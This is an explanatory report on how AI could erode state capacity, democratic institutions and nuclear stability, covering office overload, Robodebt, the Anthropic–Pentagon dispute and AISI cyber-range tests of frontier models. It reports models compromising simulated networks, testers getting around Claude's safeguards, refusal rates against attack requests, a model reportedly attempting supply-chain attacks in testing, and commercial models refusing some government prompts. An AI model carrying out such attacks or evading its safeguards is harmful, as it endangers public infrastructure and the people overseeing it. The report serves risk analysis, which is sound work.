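# How AI Could Weaken States, Democratic Institutions and National Security, and Whether That Could Lead to Catastrophe

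## How failing institutions can lead to catastrophe

Societies govern and defend themselves through institutions such as tax offices, courts, electoral systems, armies, and the arrangements that keep nuclear-armed rivals from attacking each other. Artificial intelligence (AI) could improve some of these, but it could also weaken them. Some researchers think the damage might become severe enough to kill very many people, or to leave a society unable to cope with a separate disaster on that scale.

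*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives an early account of how AI could raise the risk of nuclear war by weakening deterrence. Deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. AI, together with other new technologies, could let one state track another's missiles, submarines and command systems closely enough to destroy them. A state that fears for its arsenal then has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if no AI system took part in the fighting. *Thinking About Risks From AI* says only that the plausibility of this scenario remains to be seen. Any argument that AI could lead to catastrophe by weakening institutions needs the same three parts: an AI capability, an institution that the capability weakens, and a route from the weakened institution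 to mass harm.

An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and norms that organises collective action. A court system is one example. Deterrence is a looser one because no single body runs it, but it also depends on shared expectations and procedures. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, including raising taxes, delivering services, enforcing law and defending territory. Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race for more arms. *Converging Risks* (2026), a report from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank, attributes this stability to credible deterrence, reliable signals and enough time to deliberate.

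A threat model describes a chain of events that leads from an actor or condition to a harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids the term because "threat" implies someone who intends harm, and some AI risks involve no such person. The definition here includes conditions as well as actors so that it covers those risks.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very many deaths or lasting damage to civilisation. Chin roughly defines the scale as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), classifies crises by how far they exceed a state's ability to respond. Emergencies call for a local response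 and disasters for a regional one. Catastrophes demand the highest level of response and are at first unmanageable or mismanaged, while existential events would overwhelm every state. Under this classification, the same epidemic could be a disaster in a capable state and a catastrophe in a severely weakened one.

### Three roles for institutional failure

Institutional failure can cause a catastrophe directly, without a second disaster in between, and nuclear war is the clearest case. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning satellite system, Oko, produced a false alarm, which FAS recounts that the officer Stanislav Petrov disregarded. Much depended on his willingness to doubt the system. Garcia (2025), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, worries that commanders may come to rely on AI recommendations instead of waiting for detailed analysis, and ranks the integration of AI into nuclear command,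 control and communications as the most serious long-term risk.

Institutional failure can also be a catastrophe in itself. A tyranny that nobody could ever remove might kill relatively few people and still qualify, because a humanity that can no longer correct its rulers has permanently lost much of what it could have become. To qualify, the tyranny must be permanent and extend across humanity. A dictatorship that rules one country and falls after thirty years is horrific, but it does not meet those conditions.

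Finally, failing institutions can be a risk factor, a condition that raises the chance of catastrophe without being a catastrophe itself. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the idea in *The Precipice* (2020). For example, a health ministry that has lost its experts may fail to contain an outbreak it did not cause. CNAS similarly argues that AI tools can erode a state's ability to cope with crises by degrading the information the public relies on, which makes catastrophes more likely and more harmful. A risk factor matters more when the risk it acts on is larger.

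Most political damage plays none of these roles, though a rigged election, a corrupt ministry or a ransomware attack that shuts a tax office for a month can ruin lives and bring down governments. FAS grades harm by its magnitude, its duration and its "systemic depth", meaning how far it reaches into political, economic and social life and how easily people can remedy it. A stolen election reaches far into political life, but it does not by itself kill on a catastrophic scale, and courts, voters or a later government may undo it. Calling it a direct cause of catastrophe requires showing a plausible path to mass death, and calling it a lasting catastrophe requires explaining why nobody could reverse it.

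"Risk factor" is the easiest label to misuse, because almost any misfortune leaves a society slightly less able to handle the next one. If that were enough, almost any political problem would count as a risk factor. A serious argument has to specify which other catastrophe the institutional damage makes more likely or more severe, and explain how.

### Accidents, misuse and structural risk

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, analysts mostly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly when the user intends harm, as when a fraudster automates phishing with fake audio. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. Both categories describe only the last step in the events that lead to harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which arises from how a technology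 changes the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions, and how those surroundings shape the technology in turn.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the railways of 1914 as an example. On one prominent reading of the First World War, Europe's rail schedules interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which helped to turn defensive fears into a general war. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is whether the risk would fall if one malicious person were removed or one engineer were more careful. In 1914, a calmer general would have faced the same timetable, and a search for accidents or misuse would have found nothing because the trains worked as designed and nobody misused them.

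Structural pressures can also cause what looks like an ordinary accident. After an Uber self-driving car was involved in a fatal crash in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

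A regulator can change such incentives within a country, but no authority stands above competing countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and the machine speed of those weapons put American forces at a disadvantage. Even if both sides sincerely hold that position, they can both end up with autonomous weapons.

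Structural risk is hard to separate from other categories of AI risk. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, argues that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, and if that is right, calling a risk structural does little to distinguish it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum essay, grants that structural risks overlap with misuse and accidents, and that the boundaries become vague if the category is defined by how important the structural causes are. Kilian's distinctions between the ways structure and AI affect each other are more useful than the label. Sometimes structural pressures shape how AI is used, as when a company releases an untested model because a rival is about to release its own. Sometimes an AI system changes the structure, for instance by giving attackers an advantage over defenders. The two can also reinforce each other, as when distrust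 over autonomous weapons speeds up their adoption, which deepens the distrust. Used this way, the structural view is a reason to look for the earlier causes of a risk, including one that is also an accident or misuse.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates two hypotheses about how quickly a catastrophe could arrive. On the decisive hypothesis, AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline through abrupt, large-scale events. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised. A superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips eliminates people because they might switch it off or because it can turn their bodies into more paperclips. Institutions barely matter in this scenario, since a country with excellent courts would meet the same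 end as one with corrupt courts.

Failing institutions matter a great deal under the accumulative hypothesis, which holds that smaller disruptions, each survivable, build up and interact until society has so little resilience left that some triggering event causes irreversible collapse. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, AI-made fakes have polluted public debate, criminals have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids, surveillance has spread through democracies as well as autocracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. These problems make one another worse. Governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, governments respond with still more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken with each round. Eventually society collapses after a shock that it could have absorbed if its institutions had been sound.

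The decisive and accumulative hypotheses are more similar than they look, because the accumulative scenario also ends with a triggering event. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord for the conventional view that a true existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event, and the last day of the 2040 scenario could be described that way. The hypotheses differ in when the main causes occur, and therefore in when people could intervene. If the damage builds over fifteen years, ordinary repairs to power grids, courts and public trust also protect against existential risk.

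The threshold is the weak point of the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh does not try to say where it lies, and the paper's diagram shows partial recoveries during the decline. The hypothesis is hard to test without a way to distinguish a society near the threshold from one in a temporary decline. The 2040 scenario is a thought experiment that helps readers understand the path to catastrophe, but it is not evidence that the world is on that path.

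Kasirzadeh's distinction between sudden and accumulating risks is also independent of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's distinction between structural risks and misuse. The nuclear chain is structural and sudden, whereas much of the damage in the 2040 scenario accumulates through misuse by criminals and propagandists.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

For practical work FAS uses a formula that is common among American security agencies:

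Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers the actors, intentions and capabilities that create a path to harm. Vulnerability covers the weak points that let a threat through, whether in software, infrastructure or the way an office runs. Consequence is the harm that results, including how far it spreads. Separating the three shows that one can reduce a risk without removing its source. Vaccination campaigns, for example, sharply lowered the risk from polio by making people far less vulnerable to it, although the virus still exists.

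AI can change threat, vulnerability and consequence all at once. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a companion briefing, applies these three terms to a cyberattack. AI increases the threat by speeding up reconnaissance and the writing of attack code, so people who already meant harm need less time, money and skill. The vulnerability lies in complex digital systems and in staff whom tailored deception can fool, and AI lets attackers exploit both at scale. The consequences of even a limited breach can cascade through connected systems and, at a tense moment, lead one state to misread another.

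Institutions can make themselves more vulnerable by adopting AI badly. FAS's *Converging Risks* describes public bodies that lack people who understand both the models and the work, rely on contractors, and measure success by how many AI systems they have fielded, which rewards early deployment over testing. AI can also reduce risk, since defenders can use it to find and fix security holes before attackers reach them.

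Multiplying the terms suggests more precision than they can support. Suppose that an attacker will hit one of two ministries this year. An attack on the well-defended ministry succeeds with probability 0.1, an attack on the neglected one with probability 0.9, and a success costs $100 million either way. An analyst who assigns each ministry a threat of 0.5 gets an expected loss of 5 + 45 = $50 million. But attackers look for weak targets, and one who always picks the neglected ministry causes an expected loss of $90 million. Making the well-defended ministry impregnable would then lower the analyst's estimate by $5 million without reducing the actual expected loss.

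FAS therefore calls the formula "a heuristic, and not a literal equation", and cites a 2008 critique by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. Attackers adapt, vulnerabilities shift as defenders respond, and the consequences of one event change what everyone does next. Failing institutions make the formula even harder to apply. Few if any nuclear crises have involved AI-supported decisions, so there is little evidence from which to estimate a probability. Poor oversight of a highly autonomous AI system is a vulnerability that may itself produce the threat. In the nuclear chain, governments may frighten each other without there being any aggressor to enter under "threat".

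The formula is still useful as a checklist. Analysts can use it to ask what could start the harm, what weaknesses would allow it, how far it would spread, and which of these is easiest to change. Nuclear arms control addressed more than one of these factors. Hotlines made governments less vulnerable to misreading each other, and treaties such as New START limited the size of arsenals and therefore the possible harm.

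### Seven mechanisms

There are at least seven ways AI could weaken institutions badly enough to contribute to a catastrophe. The last column gives the role each would most plausibly play.

| Area | Mechanism | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| State capacity | Government offices face more AI-generated work than they can handle, automate their decisions and come to depend on a few AI companies | Risk factor |
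| State capacity | AI helps attackers to disable public services and infrastructure | Risk factor |
| State capacity | States need fewer workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and citizens lose influence over them (gradual disempowerment) | Lasting catastrophe |
| Democratic institutions | AI persuasion and fabricated content damage elections and public trust | Risk factor |
| Democratic institutions | A small group uses AI in place of human supporters to seize power and keep it | Lasting catastrophe |
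| National security | AI advice hurries or distorts military decisions in a crisis | Direct cause |
| National security | AI makes nuclear forces look easier to find and destroy | Direct cause |

Gradual disempowerment does not fit neatly into its group, because a state that no longer needs its people may become more capable, at least by the usual measures, while its people become less able to make it serve them.

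## Government offices under overload, automation and dependence on AI companies

A government office can lose much of its capacity without anyone attacking it. Applications, complaints and court filings used to take effort to write, which limited how many an office received. Language models, the AI systems that generate text, remove most of that effort, but an official still has to read and check each submission and take responsibility for the decision. An office that falls behind can use AI for some of the reading and deciding. It then depends on software that its staff may be unable to check, and on a few companies that understand the software better than any government does.

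### Overload

Consider an office that can handle 100 cases a day. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random, take varying amounts of time and wait in a single line. As long as arrivals stay below capacity, the average time in days from arrival to decision is:

Average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

| Cases arriving per day | Average time to a decision | Average number of open cases |
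|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 4 |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| 110 | Grows without limit | Grows by about 10 a day |

If an office can handle 100 cases a day, going from 95 new cases a day to 99 adds about 4% to the workload and makes people wait five times as long. At 110 a day, the backlog reaches about 2,500 cases after 250 working days, which is 25 days of work for the entire staff, and it keeps growing. Real cases pass through several desks and take much longer than in this example, and managers can hire people or pay overtime. But in any office that runs close to its limit, a small increase in work can cause a large increase in delay.

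AI-written material can also reduce an office's capacity. If staff need 10% longer for each case because any document might be fake, an office that could handle 100 cases a day can handle only about 91. If it receives 95 a day, it now falls behind even with no increase in cases.

Government agencies received mass submissions before language models existed. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stop internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had sent 7.7 million of them with automated software. Many of the fakes repeated the same text, which made them easier to spot, but a language model can word every comment differently.

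More recent cases suggest that people are using AI in this way. In 2025 Southern California's air-quality regulator received more than 20,000 emails opposing a proposal to cut pollution from gas heaters, and the *Los Angeles Times* later traced them to a campaign that used an AI platform. Some of the supposed senders told staff that they had not written the emails. California's community colleges counted 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024 and about 223,000 suspected fake enrolments, many by fraudsters who wanted student aid and could have a chatbot do the coursework. By November 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 court decisions about filings with material that AI had invented, usually citations of nonexistent cases, each of which someone had to look for.

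These counts show that the extra work exists, but not that it has pushed any office past its capacity. Five hundred decisions are few compared with the millions of filings that courts receive each year, although Charlotin could count only the fabrications that somebody noticed. It is also unclear how much of the college fraud needed AI. Offices can defend themselves by checking identities, charging fees or limiting how often one person may file, but these measures make it harder for honest people to apply, especially those with the least money and the fewest documents.

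### Delegation and loss of skill

Early trials give overloaded offices some reason to try AI. In late 2024 the UK's Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a 7.4-hour working day. If staff spent all the saved time on casework, an office that can handle 100 cases a day could handle about 106, which would be enough to keep up with 105 new cases a day but not 110.

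The civil servants estimated those savings themselves, so the figure is uncertain. The Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller evaluation that included set tasks. Staff with Copilot wrote summaries faster and better than colleagues without it, but they analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no evidence that the time saved had raised its productivity.

Speed also matters less if officials stop checking the AI's work. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, or to stop looking for other evidence. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) explains why a sensible official might do this. An AI system supplies one polished draft, which is quick to approve. To reject it, the official has to go back to the files and write a new one while other cases wait. The official still signs the decision and takes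 the blame if it is wrong, but the software has already selected the evidence and framed the answer. Overload makes this worse because the office lacks time to check.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used software far cruder than a language model and wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It took a welfare recipient's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, would appear to have hidden earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. Recipients then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Staff had previously made about 20,000 such checks a year, and under Robodebt the government made as many in a week.

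Niu says the algorithm insulated Australia's Cabinet from the policy's effects on people. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme put much more of the blame on ministers and officials. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging would need a change in the law, and nobody told the Cabinet. People made the bad decision and ignored the complaints, though automation made it easy to repeat that decision hundreds of thousands of times.

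Australia had another, smaller failure in 2025, when the consultancy Deloitte delivered a review of the computer system that penalises welfare claimants. The government published it without anyone at the department noticing that it contained nonexistent references and a made-up quotation from the judgment in a Robodebt case. A university researcher found the errors, and Deloitte, which had used a language model, refunded part of its A$440,000 fee.

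It is harder to establish whether officials who use AI for years lose the ability to work without it. The nearest evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so something else may explain part of the fall. Still, the fall appeared within months among doctors who already had the skill, and new officials who have always worked with AI may never learn to do their work without it.

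### Does AI destroy institutions?

*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025), by two law professors at Boston University, calls current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", partly because expertise is lost. The paper argues that the norms and roles of a field such as law or education survive because people practise them together and pass them on.

They argue that AI first erodes expertise, because newcomers learn by doing the work that AI now takes over. AI also lets offices skip steps in making decisions. A slow procedure gives people chances to object, and people accept unwelcome decisions partly because they trust the procedure. When an AI system goes straight to an answer, the office loses those chances and some of that trust. Finally, AI isolates people. Someone used to a machine that adapts to every preference gets less practice with colleagues who disagree,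 and may lose patience with rules and roles altogether.

In January 2026, Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a reply to Hartzog and Silbey that asks what they are comparing AI with. They admit that institutions have been fragile for some time, but they mostly describe how institutions should work. For someone who cannot afford a lawyer, the alternative to imperfect help from AI is no help. Likewise, a claimant who has waited eight months for a careful decision might prefer a slightly worse one next week. Paul Horwitz discusses the article and the reply together in a review for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship. He mentions two reasons for caution about Perlman, neither of which invalidates his question: Perlman's law school promotes AI enthusiastically, and he drafted the reply with Claude, a language model.

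Perlman is right about the present, and the UK trials support his case better than the claim that AI is a death sentence. But a fair comparison also has to include the same office in ten years, after its most experienced people have retired, which a three-month trial cannot measure. Hartzog and Silbey's claim about expertise could be correct even if every short trial finds a benefit. Testing it would mean following staff for years and regularly asking them to work without AI.

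The other two charges are weaker for government offices. An office can keep points where someone can object, for instance by requiring a second official to read every refusal. Horwitz finds the isolation charge the hardest to dispute, but it concerns society at large more than a tax office, where supervisors and rules still force people to deal with each other. He also doubts that AI is the original cause. He thinks commitment to institutions was declining well before language models and that AI speeds up the decline.

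### Failures that nobody sees

Niu's main worry is that an office that stopped checking its AI would not learn of problems even from complaints. He takes the name "Chancellor Trap" from imperial China, where emperors had the final say but could not read every report, so the people who handled the reports gained power.

Niu sees modern equivalents of two problems at Chinese imperial courts in language models that agree with their users, search systems that choose which documents an official reads, and drafts that officials approve unchanged. In one famous story, the Qin chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor, called it a horse and later punished the officials who contradicted him. Afterwards nobody at court dared to correct him. Under the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs who carried urgent military messages gained the power to decide which ones the emperor saw first. If these AI tools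 work smoothly enough, an office may absorb its own errors and the public may never hear of them.

Niu tests one implication with data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. The outcome is whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, lists at least one incident for a country in a given year. The predictor is the country's score the year before on the United Nations' Online Service Index, which measures how far a government has moved its services online. The model compares each country with itself in other years and allows for a general trend over time.

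In the main model, a rise of 0.1 in the index, which runs from 0 to 1, goes with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance that the database lists an incident (coefficient −1.004, standard error 0.498). This result is significant only at the 10% level. A second model, a conditional logit, gives a result significant at the 5% level, but it drops every country that had an incident in all years or in none, leaving six countries and 48 of the 80 observations. Niu finds no clear relationship between online services and the number of incidents per person. He calls the exercise a plausibility probe and does not claim to show causation.

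Even that may overstate the evidence. The United Nations publishes the index only every second year, so 80 observations contain fewer than 80 separate measurements. A government can put its services online without using any AI. The database includes failures by private companies, such as a crash involving a self-driving car. Countries with better digital services might also have fewer failures, which would produce the same numbers. The study therefore adds almost nothing to the evidence that governments are hiding AI failures from themselves. Its account of how they might do so is more useful, because an office can check whether it is doing the same.

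Niu recommends deliberate friction, in which an office records which documents an AI system retrieved and left out, makes officials pause before they approve important decisions, and gives people a real way to contest the result. An office could also plant known errors in a few drafts each month and count how many its staff catch. These measures take time, so overloaded offices are the least likely to adopt them.

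### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Most governments buy their language models from companies. The clearest test so far of who depends on whom is the dispute between Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that neither side disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its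 chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the company thought existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk if it refused, which would cut it off from defence work, and said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told defence contractors to stop doing business with it.

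Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In Washington, an appeals court voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation made under the other law. The Associated Press reported in *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) that the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that its motive did not matter. The majority found that the department could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised. The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but other federal agencies can still buy it.

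The dispute was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government asked the court to refuse, Foretek (2026) reported on 18 November in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

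The department depended on Claude in the short run. In March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quoted a *Washington Post* report that Claude was "deeply embedded in the military's systems" and that the Pentagon was still using it to support its bombing campaign in Iran. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse notes that the department also wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning contractors from using it. But Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. If a government can replace one company within months, it depends less on that company than on the small group of companies it can choose from.

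The episode gives little support to the fear that an AI company can dictate to a powerful state. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the two limits, which existed only in the contract. The government could threaten much of the company's business. But Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that armed forces cannot plan properly if a supplier they rely on keeps control over lawful uses. That is a good reason to settle the terms before buying or to choose another supplier. Both courts left the department free to buy elsewhere. A smaller country with fewer suppliers and less leverage over them would be in a much weaker position.

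### What governments know about the models

The department also misunderstood the technology it had bought. Its entire justification for the designation was in a four-page memorandum, and much of its risk assessment assumed that Anthropic could access Claude after the department had installed it. The government has since backed away from that claim. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* quotes Lin's conclusion that the assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works", which the company could easily have corrected.

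A developer's training affects which requests a model refuses, and even someone who knows how the software is installed cannot get a complete list of future refusals from the finished model. At a hearing in May, one of the appeal judges, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other such model, so an objection based on opacity would apply equally to the department's next supplier.

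Civilian agencies can also run into refusals from commercial AI models. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, was using the standard commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the problem. Still, a health agency would want to discover such refusals before a fast-moving outbreak, not during one.

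The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 leaves most of that work with the companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six AI companies, including Anthropic, signed it. Each company is to monitor its own models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an external auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or require a single testing method. The auditors report to the company's board committee, so the accord may help companies learn more without informing officials much.

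CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the accord's timetable, which the White House announced on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then. No new law allows the government to punish a company that misses a date.

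The European Union has stronger powers on paper. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, require access to the models and their source code, and test the models itself or appoint experts to do so. It can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers date only from August 2026, and the Act does not cover AI that governments use exclusively for military or national security purposes, so it would not have settled a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

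Governments also need people who can use their legal powers. In 2023 the UK founded a public institute to test advanced models, now called the AI Security Institute, and the United States created a counterpart soon afterwards. In 2024 the two tested a version of Claude before its release and found that they could get around its safeguards in most cases. Institutes like these give a government its own source of knowledge. But the British institute relies on companies to grant access voluntarily, and a few hundred specialists cannot advise every office that buys a chatbot. The shortage FAS describes, of staff who understand both the models and the work, is in those offices.

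### From a weak office to a catastrophe

Overload, automation or dependence on AI companies could contribute to a catastrophe only if it weakened an office that protects the public from a very large hazard, such as an agency that watches for epidemics or inspects nuclear reactors. The hazard would also have to arrive while the office was weak and no one else could step in.

A disease agency that receives more reports than its staff can read might use a language model to rank them. The model could put an unusual cluster of pneumonia near the bottom of the list, and the staff could miss it because the epidemiologist who would have recognised it has retired and her successors have always worked from the ranking. If the agency notices two weeks late and infections double every three days, there will be about 25 times as many by then. Each step is plausible on its own, but there is no documented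 case of all of them happening together.

If agencies shared suppliers, several safeguards would be more likely to fail at once. Suppose each of ten agencies has a 1% chance of being unable to work on a given day. The chance that all ten are down together is 1 in 10²⁰ if they fail independently, but 1 in 100 if they all rely on one model and fail only when it does. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals and airports. Most affected organisations recovered within days, partly because their staff could switch to paper and repair machines by hand.

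That ability to fall back is the easiest link for a government to protect. An agency can run without its AI tools for a day each month, keep a second supplier under contract and have new staff work through some cases before they see a model's recommendation. These measures reduce capacity in ordinary times. Being able to fall back matters most in offices that deal with fast-moving hazards, because the usual ways of correcting a government are slow. Australia took about four years to stop Robodebt, even with courts, journalists and hundreds of thousands of people who knew that their own debts were wrong.

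## Cyberattacks on public services and infrastructure

A cyberattack can stop an office's work overnight. An AI-assisted attack would become a catastrophe only if it disabled one service and the failure then spread to the services that depend on it, until the government could no longer pay people, collect taxes or keep hospitals running. Tests from 2026 give strong evidence that AI systems can find and exploit flaws in software. Most of the evidence for the later steps, in which services fail and the failures spread, comes from attacks that people carried out before AI was much use to them.

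### How well AI models can hack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

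A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, so it is more relevant to power and water systems than an office network is.

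Both ranges are easy targets because nobody defends them, they lack common defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

AISI also estimates how long a cyber task the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The exact rate is uncertain because the tests have become too easy. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI capped how much text it could process.

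On 1 December AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which it had spent five months building. The simulated company encrypts or signs its internal traffic, runs automated protection on its machines and manages them from a separate workstation. The designers did not deliberately add a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168.

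Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the test's limits. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and one standard Windows protection. No security team watched the network, and a configuration mistake let the models start closer to their target than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He still thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he was concerned because many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

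OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity when it released the model in September, the first of its models to reach that level, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. AISI said the Zero Energy results support the rating. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in tests on real software and hardware the model solved none of the "Elite" challenges, though its success rate on "Hard" ones was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

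Most people cannot use these abilities freely. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with attacks. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would need about eight tries for an even chance of one success. OpenAI also monitors accounts, so an attacker might not get eight tries. But safeguards like these offer little protection once anyone can download and modify a comparable model. Haigh expects such a model during 2027, because AISI finds that downloadable models trail the best ones by four to six months.

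### What AI agents have done unprompted

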